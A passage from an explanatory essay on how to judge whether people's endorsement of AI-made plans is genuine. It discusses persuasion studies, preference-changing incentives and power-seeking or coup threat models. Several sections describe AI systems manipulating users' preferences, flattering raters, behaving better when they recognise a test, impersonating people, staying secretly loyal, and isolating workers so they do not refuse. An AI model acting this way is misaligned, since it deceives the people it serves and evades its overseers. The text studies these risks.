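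McKee and colleagues treat each decision to accept or reject advice as a revealed preference, but their main results cover how often people cooperated, not how often they took the advice. Even a high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because the planner recommended nearly every link it could between two cooperators. Each cooperator gains 0.05 a round from such a link, so people would accept it for the money alone. A cooperator who links to someone who keeps his money loses 0.05 a round unless that person starts cooperating. The planner often recommended these links too, especially early in the game, and how often cooperators accepted them would be better evidence of whether they trusted the planner or shared its aim.

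Players could also accept a link without endorsing the strategy behind it. They saw recommendations about their own links, and each person played under only one planner, so nobody could compare planners. Some might have objected if they had known that uncooperative players never earned less on average than cooperators. Others might have accepted this in exchange for groups that were richer and more equal than under the other planners.

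People could judge that trade-off if someone explained the strategy to them, and a follow-up experiment suggests this is feasible. The researchers wrote a simpler planner that considered only the round number and whether the two people had just cooperated. It advised breaking a link between a cooperator and an uncooperative player 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. It raised cooperation about as much as the original planner, and its rule is short enough for a group to read and vote on. McKee and colleagues also suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the planner, which would show more about whether they endorse it than their acceptance of single links does.

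### Agreeing with a statement that an AI wrote

Both games measured what people chose. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, instead asked people whether they agreed with written statements. They reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts these predictions as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. The members then rank these statements, criticise the best one, and get a revised version. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

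*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of the study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, though a large minority still preferred the human mediators' statements. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but it is unclear how much of their agreement the AI produced.

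Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election did the most to win people's approval. They acknowledge that an AI seeking approval from a much larger group might write short, bland statements. Nearly everyone can agree that "people should pay their fair share of tax", for example, but that doesn't help anyone set a rate. Agreeing with a statement also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Tessler and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people who never meet will accept and carry out what they agreed to, without the trust that talking face to face can build.

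*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and Palomo Hernández's point that whoever chooses the target, the training data and the way of combining opinions has already decided what deliberation is for. These objections matter less when a group has to meet a deadline than when it is still working out what it wants. A mediator that hides a real disagreement can give a planner a false idea of what people will support.

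Few people have time to take part in deliberation. Even with an AI mediator, they have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but a representative's approval is only a prediction of what the person would say. Simulated votes differed from real ones in the investment game, which is a reason to check such predictions with the people concerned, particularly before asking them to act on the result.

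### Deciding, advising and checking

Someone can like a plan and still deny that an AI has the right to impose it. Whether people accept an AI's authority seems to depend partly on its role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people resist letting AI make moral decisions. They tend to think such decisions need a mind capable of compassion, and they want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Xu and colleagues found that people follow an AI supervisor's ethical advice less than a human's, which suggests they are also wary of AI as a moral adviser.

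Nyilasy and colleagues tested a narrower role, in which the AI only checks that a company follows rules people have already set. In one study, 259 people read about a shoe company that had either an AI or one of its executives check its factories for ethical problems. On average, they rated their likelihood of buying the shoes 4.9 out of 7 with the AI and 4.5 with the executive. Students gave similar answers about milk and T-shirts. In a study of a bank, participants rated both whether the checker had acted appropriately and whether they would bank there, and the combined score was 5.2 for the AI and 4.2 for the human. They also thought the human was more likely to have ulterior motives.

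The comparison favours the AI because the human had a conflict of interest. The companies paid their executives according to profits, so an executive who found a problem might lose money. A fairer test would include an independent inspector. The participants were also customers reading about a company, not workers the AI was checking, and most of the questions were about buying things.

An AI can also serve its owner's motives without having any of its own. In another of the studies, some people read that the checker had previously put money ahead of ethics. They still rated the AI's ulterior motives lower than the human's (4.8 compared with 5.3 out of 7). A company could exploit this by giving an AI a job people wouldn't trust an executive to do and setting it up to overlook the same problems.

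A planning AI often combines all three roles. The warehouse's AI might assign shifts, suggest swaps and record who turned up. Dev may trust its attendance records and still think only his manager should decide who works late. Asking him whether he accepts "the AI" would miss this difference. A survey about AI in government has the same problem if it doesn't distinguish an AI that checks whether officials followed the rules on benefits from one that decides how much people get.

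Researchers could separate legitimacy from endorsement by changing the named issuer, as in the coins task, and measuring approval instead of compliance. If approval changes with the name, people are judging the issuer as well as the plan. Researchers could also ask people who dislike the plan whether the issuer still had the right to set it.

### Whether endorsement shows that an AI is aligned

The AI's rota wins 19 votes out of 20 by putting the whole burden on one packer, so the vote doesn't show that the rota serves the packers. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained to win votes could favour a majority in this way. They think the problem was less severe in their game because the better-off player was in the minority.

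That player could also protect herself somewhat by no longer contributing. The team trained another version of the AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. In the real game, the richer player soon stopped putting money in, everyone lost out, and 57% of players overall preferred the original AI's rule. Dev can't do the same if he might be fired for refusing shifts, so a rota that exploits him could stay popular for much longer.

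People can also endorse a plan because they misunderstand it. Suppose packers try a new rota in June and like the long weekends, but don't realise it will require six-day weeks in December. Their approval is sincere, but the plan may still be bad for them. The investment game mostly avoided this problem because the final game worked just like the trial, but few real plans are so predictable.

One reply is to inform people before they vote. The manager could give a random half of the packers a page explaining how the rota works in December and who does the late shifts. If only 50% of those who read the page support the rota, compared with 80% of the others, much of its support depends on people not knowing those facts. Someone other than the AI should write the page. This works even for plans that rely on uncertainty, such as the one for the two mountain roads, because drivers can vote on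 the AI's method without knowing each morning's weather.

Tessler and colleagues describe how citizens' assemblies hear from experts and deliberative polls give people balanced briefings. Both methods take a lot of time, and groups with more time and money can gain too much influence. Informed voters can also vote selfishly. If Dev's colleagues learn that he is doing all the late shifts, some may change their votes out of fairness, while others may be relieved that it isn't them.

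So minorities still need protection even when people are informed. The designers of an AI can change how it weighs people's views. Tessler and colleagues mention that several ways of doing this were tested in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, from counting everyone equally to counting only the least satisfied person. Suppose 19 packers rate the AI's rota 8 out of 10 and Dev rates it 1, while everyone rates the old one 6. The AI's rota wins if everyone counts equally, because it averages 7.65, but the old one wins by 6 to 1 if only the least satisfied person counts.

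The second method protects Dev but rewards exaggeration. A colleague who wants the AI's rota could rate the old one 0, and the AI's would win by 1 to 0. The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly to avoid this, but rankings, like votes, don't show how much worse off Dev would be. Protecting minorities can also go too far. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the versions revised after people's criticism gave minority views too much weight.

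A limit that applies to everyone is harder to manipulate. For example, the packers could agree that nobody works more than three late shifts a month, whatever the AI predicts about refusals. Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could build similar constraints into the AI's objective. For group statements, *Habermolt* cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, so that a minority gets its own statement rather than a clause in someone else's. This suits a discussion better than a rota, because the warehouse can use only one rota at a time.

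These protections make endorsement better evidence that a plan is good for people, but they do less to show what the AI's goal is. An AI whose goal is to win votes and one whose goal is the packers' welfare may produce the same rota as long as the packers understand it and can reject it. Koster and colleagues trained their AI to win votes, so its success shows mainly that it learned how to win them. To tell the two apart, the manager would have to look for cases where a worse plan would win more votes, such as a rota with a pleasant June and a terrible December, and see which plan the AI proposes.

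However, people can't hold an informed vote on every plan. When patients objected to how the United States allocated donated kidneys, public consultation led to a new formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but Tessler and colleagues note that the process took 20 years. If an AI issues a new rota every month, there is much less time to find out whether people endorse it. The packers would do better to vote on the limits that every rota must respect, and to vote again after they have worked through a December.

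## Finding out whether the AI produced the endorsement

Suppose the AI that draws up the packers' rotas also answers their questions before they vote on one. It talks to each packer by phone for 15 minutes, and 65% then say that people ought to follow its rota. If the AI could have won the same majority for the opposite rota, the vote mostly measures how persuasive the AI is, even though nobody threatened the packers and they had time to think. The manager then learns little from the vote about which rota is better.

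The employer's AI changed what workers believed, but not what they wanted, when it recommended too many transfers to the new warehouse. An AI may also change what people want. Preferences that the AI's actions can change are called influenceable. If the packers' preferences are influenceable, asking them whether they like the rota is no longer an independent check on the AI that wrote it.

### How an AI can learn to change its users

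A news website might score its recommendation program on how accurately it predicts which articles readers will click. The program can raise its score by learning more about readers or by making them easier to predict, for example by driving away those with unusual tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) regard the second method as a form of cheating, because the program changes the task instead of doing it as intended. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm gets a driver to brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

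In their terms, an incentive to change users is *present* whenever changing them would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* if the system would never learn to change them, for example because training rewards only immediate results, and *revealed* if the system would learn to. A developer can therefore reveal an incentive by changing how a system learns, without changing its goal.

Krueger and colleagues tested programs in a game where each one plays against its own past self. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers wanted programs that ignored the future, so a program passed if it refused to cooperate. With ordinary training, programs nearly always passed. The team then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring. Many programs now failed, because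 this second layer of training favoured those that gave up points now to gain more later.

The team also simulated a news service, where programs trained with the second layer predicted clicks better and changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so weaker programs may not have been good enough to exploit the incentive. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing an article always made readers more interested in its topic. The simulation therefore shows that a training method can increase such changes, but not how much real readers would change. Moving programs between copies of the simulation, so that no program benefited from the changes it had made, solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news service.

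A company could unintentionally repeat this with rotas. Suppose it runs 20 versions of its planning AI and each month replaces the four lowest-rated versions with copies of the highest-rated. Some versions will survive because they write better rotas, but others may survive because they make packers easier to please, and the company couldn't tell which from the approval ratings alone.

### Earlier or later preferences

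*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning to cover people who change. The usual model scores everything the AI does with one fixed function, whereas in the extended model the score depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state.

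In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. An AI that tries to maximize the total of the scores Bob gives along the way will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The same problem can arise with work shifts. Suppose Carla rates a month of day shifts 8 out of 10 and a month of night shifts 4. The AI could put her on nights and send her daily messages about how independent night workers are. After two months, she would rate nights 9 and days 3. The table adds up her ratings over a year of each plan.

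| Which preferences count | Days | Nights | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 96 | 48 | Days |
| Those she has each month | 96 | 98 | Nights |
| Those she has at the end | 96 | 108 | Nights |

If she stays on days, her preferences don't change, so days score 96 on every row. Nights score 98 on the second row because she spends two months at 4 and ten at 9.

Counting only Carla's first preferences would protect her from the messages, but it would also hold her to opinions she might have good reason to drop. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still believes in unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging those habits. The rule also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once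 he had it. An AI that serves his first preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life.

If an AI is judged by a person's final preferences, it can do anything that leaves her satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compare this to how developers train chatbots on people's ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery, a confident tone or omissions.

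If each month is judged by the preferences Carla has that month, the result depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Nights overtake days only after ten months, so an AI that planned six months ahead wouldn't influence Carla. But an AI with a short horizon could still influence people when the benefit is immediate. Clickbait gets clicks today but later makes readers trust the website less, and only an AI with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account.

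A more cautious rule lets the AI act only if every set of preferences rates the result at least as highly as leaving the person alone. This rules out nights, which score 48 against 96 by Carla's first preferences. But suppose the 4 and the 9 are a frightened child's ratings of swimming lessons before and after learning to swim. The rule would forbid the lessons too. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or can be too cautious to be useful. They also point out that the same numbers can seem sinister or harmless depending on the story attached to them. To judge what happened to Carla, we need to know how the AI changed her mind as well as how her ratings changed.

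### How much an AI can change in one conversation

This would matter little in practice if AI systems could barely change anyone's opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

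To give the people a good chance of winning, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

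| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of people. An AI this persuasive could get a plan approved that voters would otherwise have rejected.

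The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The number of false claims a partner made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were. A manager therefore can't find out whether the packers have the relevant facts by asking them whether they feel well informed.

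In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When the researchers offered the donors a new bonus about four and a half months after the fund-raising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

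A single conversation can therefore swing a vote held the same afternoon but probably won't change what most people think next year. But a planning AI may talk to the same people every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Their participants had also agreed to a paid online study in which they argued about policies with an unfamiliar AI. Packers might resist more when the conversation is about their own evenings, or less when the AI has been right about their shifts for months.

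### What happens when nobody asks the AI to persuade

The AI systems in those experiments had instructions to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It searched for signs that a conversation might disempower the user in one of three ways. The conversation could distort her picture of reality, for example if the AI agrees that her family is spying on her. It could replace her value judgements, for example if she lets the AI decide whether her partner is a bad person. Or it could replace her actions, for example if she sends an AI-written message that doesn't reflect what she cares about.

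To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same scale to rate four conditions that might increase the risk, including emotional attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority.

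Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

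These are counts of conversations that *could* mislead someone. To count those that did, the researchers looked for signs such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no conversations in which someone had adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A person whose values the AI had completely changed wouldn't regret anything, so this method would miss the cases in which an AI had produced someone's endorsement.

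The classification is also less precise than it may appear. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. When the study came out in January 2026, two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the findings are not flattering to the company.

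Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users may like being agreed with, or they may want someone else to decide. Either way, a company that judges its planning AI by users' ratings may be rewarding conversations it should worry about. These conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know whether the cause was the models, the users or who chose to leave ratings.

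### A test with three groups

A company can measure its own AI's influence by comparing people who have talked to the AI with similar people who haven't. Suppose a retailer with 600 packers is considering a new rota. It randomly splits the packers into three groups of 200.

1. The first group reads a short description of the rota and has no contact with the planning AI.
2. The second also reads a page of neutral information, including the arguments against the rota, by someone with no stake in it.
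3. The third reads the short description and then talks with the planning AI for 15 minutes.

Everyone then says anonymously whether people ought to follow the rota. The company asks all three groups again six weeks later, before the rota starts, so that working it doesn't affect their answers. The results below are invented.

| Group | Approval at first | Approval after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
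| No contact | 40% | 40% |
| Neutral information | 45% | 45% |
| Talked with the planning AI | 65% | 50% |

The AI raised approval by 25 percentage points compared with no contact. Of every 100 packers who talked with it, 65 approved, and at least 25 of them did so because of the conversation. The number is higher if the AI also talked some packers out of approving. Neutral information accounts for only 5 of the 25 points, so the other 20 came from something else in the conversation. After six weeks, 15 of those 20 points had disappeared.

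The company should therefore not report that 65% of its packers endorse the rota. A figure of 45–50% is easier to defend, and it means the packers are about evenly split.

With 200 people in each group, chance could shift these differences by nearly 10 points either way. The AI's initial lead over the neutral page is clearly real, though its true size could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. The 5-point lead that remains after six weeks could be due to chance. The company would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. A warehouse with 20 packers can't run this test and would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

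Questioning the first two groups again is also important. If approval in the neutral group had also dropped, from 45% to 30%, the likely explanation would be an event in those six weeks that turned people in every group against the rota, and the AI's lead over the neutral page would still be 20 points.

The test measures influence, which isn't always manipulation. The AI may have told packers something true and important that the neutral page left out, such as the fact that the new rota ends split shifts. In that case, the packers who talked with it were better informed, and some may later have forgotten a good reason for approving. To check, an independent reader could pick out the accurate claims from the conversations and give them in writing to a fourth group. If approval there also reaches 65%, the facts were enough to produce the extra approval. If it stays near 45%, the extra approval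 came from false claims or from the way the AI talked to people.

A fifth group could talk with the same AI after the company instructs it to argue against the rota. If approval falls to about 20%, the AI can move people equally far in either direction, and their approval depends mainly on which side it argues. If approval falls only to 42%, the case for the rota is probably stronger than the case against it.

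The staff who run the test should also keep the planning AI from learning which conversations are part of it, because an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it. If packers are likely to talk about these conversations in the canteen, the staff should put everyone in a warehouse in the same group, though the test would then need more participants.

### Proposals to govern how preferences change

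A test of this kind shows how much an AI influenced people, but not how much influence it should be allowed to have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers measure and limit changes in people's preferences instead of assuming that preferences are fixed. The AI would still try to make people's lives go well, but only within five constraints.

The AI should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values, for example by offering Carla so much overtime that she never sees the children she is earning for. The person should still support what happened when she looks back on it. There should be a limit on how far and how fast the AI changes her preferences. It shouldn't worsen any factual mistakes behind those preferences. The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

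The limit on influence is the most useful of the five for judging endorsement, because a company can check it with the three-group test. In simplified notation, it is:

**Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B**

Here θₜ is a person's preferences at time t, π is what the AI does, and π₀ is the baseline it is compared with. E is the expected value, d is a measure of distance, and B is the total influence allowed. Suppose the company measures preferences by the approval rate and sets B at 30 points. Compared with no contact, the AI's influence was 25 points at first and 10 later, for a total of 35, so the AI fails. Compared with neutral information, its influence was 20 points and then 5, for a total of 25, so it passes. The result therefore depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right one for an AI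 tutor.

The formula also compares averages, which can hide opposing changes. If the AI made half the packers love the rota and the other half hate it, the average might not move, and the company would record no influence. It would have to look at individual changes as well.

Kanwal and Tran judge whether Carla endorses the plan in hindsight by the preferences she has at the end, and by then she likes nights. An AI that had changed her preferences enough would satisfy this constraint, so the proposal relies on its limits on influence and factual error to rule out such an AI. Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a sketch. They report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits.

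An AI can also slow changes in people's values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant and living conditions change. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and draws her towards it. The estimate lags behind, so an assistant that sticks closely to it slows her adaptation to new conditions. Tomašev et al. call this value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt more.

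In this model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if the values they share with it suit their environment poorly, so high use and close agreement can go with poor results. The model assumes that some set of values suits each environment best, which many people would dispute, and the findings come from equations and simulations, not from real users. Still, it shows why a limit on influence should compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI. If the company measured only how much Carla had changed, an assistant that stopped her from changing at all would get a perfect score.

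### Where influence becomes manipulation

Schools, advertisers and politicians change what people want all the time, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI to a stricter standard. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They point out that moral education is meant to shape people's desires, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. An AI can also undo the kind of harm it did to Bob. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

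But education and politics have safeguards that a planning AI may lack. Parents can read a textbook and complain about it, and a candidate's rivals can answer her speech. The packers' AI talks to each of them privately, can tell each something different, and has no opponent in the conversation. The manager could have another AI argue for the old rota. Even then, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their models will argue for.

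An AI's influence is easier to defend when its claims are true and include what counts against the plan, when people know that it is trying to persuade them and on whose behalf, and when they have time to argue back. It also helps if the method would work less well for a bad plan. The AI can give people evidence that a rota reduces injuries only if the rota does reduce them, but telling Carla that she is the sort of person who can handle nights works equally well for any rota with night shifts. Krueger and colleagues similarly say that they don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence.

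People disagree about cases that meet only some of these conditions. For example, an AI might make 37 true claims to a packer in 15 minutes. She may be grateful if she wants to know everything, but she can't check or answer the claims at that speed, and the AI chose which ones to make. One could fairly call this thorough or overwhelming. Asking her again whether she endorses the plan, after a week without the AI, would help to show which it was.

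A deeper dispute is whether an AI should ever try to improve someone's values. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even if it means well. Kanwal and Tran think that it can also be wrong to leave preferences alone when they result from addiction or discrimination. If Carla thinks she deserves the worst shifts because managers have always given them to her, an AI that respects her stated preference will keep giving them to her. But an AI that may correct such preferences needs some way to tell them from preferences that are merely inconvenient for the company that owns it, and that company shouldn't decide which are which.

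Consent settles some of these cases. A smoker who asks an AI to help her quit has asked it to change what she wants, while a packer who asks for her shifts next week has not. But people can change their minds about consent. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, and if it agrees, it ignores what she asked for when she was thinking about her health. She could make this easier by saying at the start how she can cancel the arrangement, perhaps by asking again the next morning.

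## Judging whether people could still refuse a harmful plan

If an AI assistant ignores a user who tries to cancel an arrangement, she may still be able to stop the arrangement by not doing her part. Similarly, a misaligned AI usually needs people to carry out a plan in the physical world, and so does a person who uses an AI to give harmful orders. When a plan depends on many people, it fails if enough of them refuse.

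Suppose the mayor of the town with the drought wants to cut off the water to a district that voted against her. An AI works out which valves to close and drafts the orders, but the plan still needs ten people, including engineers to close the valves, clerks to alter the records and guards to keep residents away from the pumping station. If the plan can't work without all ten, any one of them can stop it by refusing. The same is true if the AI came up with the plan itself, to keep more water in the reservoir, and the mayor knows nothing about it.

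In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a real case in which a software maintainer rejected harmful code that an AI agent had urged him to accept.

### What a power-seeking AI needs from people

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a six-premise argument that AI systems with the wrong goals could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity. One premise is that some AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and the next is that they will get enough of it to disempower everyone. Whether people can refuse affects whether the first leads to the second, because an AI can seek power and fail to get it.

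Carlsmith lists things that could help such an AI, including money, computing power, secrecy, automated machinery and human labour. He thinks it could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. If people refused to work for it, an AI could pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them. Some of these methods already work well. AI systems can out-persuade expert human debaters, and some people will do illegal work for money.

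An AI might also avoid giving people anything to refuse. Carlsmith notes that it could hide behind a shell company or impersonate a person, so a guard might think his orders came from the water company's head of security. It could also gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Few people would refuse to deliver parcels for a profitable firm because of what it might do with the money years later. An AI with long-term goals might also behave well until being caught would do little to stop it. By then, the engineers would have received sensible instructions for years, and fewer of them might be checking new ones.

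In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He thinks people might well correct AI systems that seek power, partly because early failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. An engineer who refuses to close a valve and says why could therefore protect people in other towns, if her explanation reaches someone who can recall the AI.

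### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments would replace people with AI one job at a time, and each replacement might look reasonable. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems can't run without human work.

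Even dictators depend on people to staff the police and the army, so they can't do too much harm to the groups those people come from, and they have to worry that police and soldiers will refuse orders. Workers have similar leverage over employers because they can strike. If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and striking workers, people lose this leverage, even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants.

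Some of the evidence for this comes from states that get most of their income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them, and they expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. But the effect isn't automatic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

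A government may also replace officials because they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't challenge authority out of personal conviction, and many ministers would consider this an advantage. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to faster rivals. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer train for it, so a town that later wanted human engineers back might struggle to find any.

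Leaders of coups have always needed soldiers and officials to support them, or at least not to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that pass every safety test but are secretly loyal to her. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might oppose them.

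These threats require different precautions. To prevent a coup, a country could make sure that no AI used by its army is controlled by a single person, and buy its systems from several suppliers. These measures wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone plotting it, even with AI systems that obey the law.

Both arguments depend on AI that can do far more of society's work than the systems of 2026 do. Luna, for example, needed people to serve in its shop and even to carry out the dismissal it had proposed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, and observes that such scenarios depend on AI progress continuing uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who see their jobs disappearing can strike or vote for limits on AI while they still have leverage.

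Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't. If they are right, refusal is most effective early on. Engineers who strike over the installation of remote-controlled valves can stop the town from running, but a year later the town may no longer need their work.

Refusal has also never been a dependable safeguard, since armies and police forces staffed entirely by people have committed terrible crimes. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but argue that regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs used to collapse eventually, and that a state run by AI might not collapse if it failed in the same way.

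### How many refusals it takes

Suppose each of the mayor's ten people has a 0.64 probability of complying, about the same as in the coins task, and decides independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. So the plan nearly always fails, even though most people are willing to help.

Now suppose the mayor has five candidates for each role and asks them in turn until one agrees. A role stays empty only if all five refuse, and the chance of this is 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%. The chance that she fills all ten roles is (1 − 0.36⁵)¹⁰, or about 94%.

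She can also automate some of the roles. The table shows how often her plan succeeds if the machines always follow instructions.

| People the plan needs | One candidate per role | Two candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 41% | 76% | 99% |

Finding a second candidate for every role helps the mayor more than automating half the roles. Unemployment can therefore make refusal less effective as much as automation can, because it gives her more people to ask.

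The 0.64 comes from a rule that harmed nobody, so we can't use it to predict how many people would cut off a district's water. The real figure might be much lower, because people have consciences, or higher, because they could lose their jobs. If it were 10%, the mayor would have almost no chance of filling every role with five candidates for each, but about a 95% chance with 50. An AI that can offer tasks on a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of registered workers might easily find 50.

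But people who refuse can also tell somebody, and much of the protection comes from those who do, because people who refuse quietly are easy to replace. With 50 candidates per role, about 90 people would turn the mayor down, and one call to a newspaper might end the plan. Even with five candidates per role, each with a 0.64 probability of complying, between five and six people refuse on average. If each of them has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that stops the plan, the mayor's chance of success falls from 94% to 34%.

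The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. If the ten workers have the same training and hear the same explanation, they may all react the same way. In the extreme case, they either all comply or all refuse, and the plan succeeds 64% of the time instead of 1%. Extra candidates wouldn't help the mayor if they reacted like everyone else, so her chance would be 64% instead of the 94% she would have if they decided independently.

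Refusals can also spread. Many people in the coins task said they would be more likely to follow the rule if others did, so an engineer who refuses in front of her colleagues may change their minds. A planning AI can prevent this by messaging each worker privately, and it could even tell each one that the other nine have agreed.

### Whether AI staff would refuse

AI models refuse some requests because developers train them to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models refuse dishonest instructions as often as people do.

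In one task, participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. For each roll, the participant earned the reported number in cents. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents, while ten sixes earned 60. The agent was either a person, who got a bonus for following the instructions, or an AI model. In another task, the agent declared the participant's income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax.

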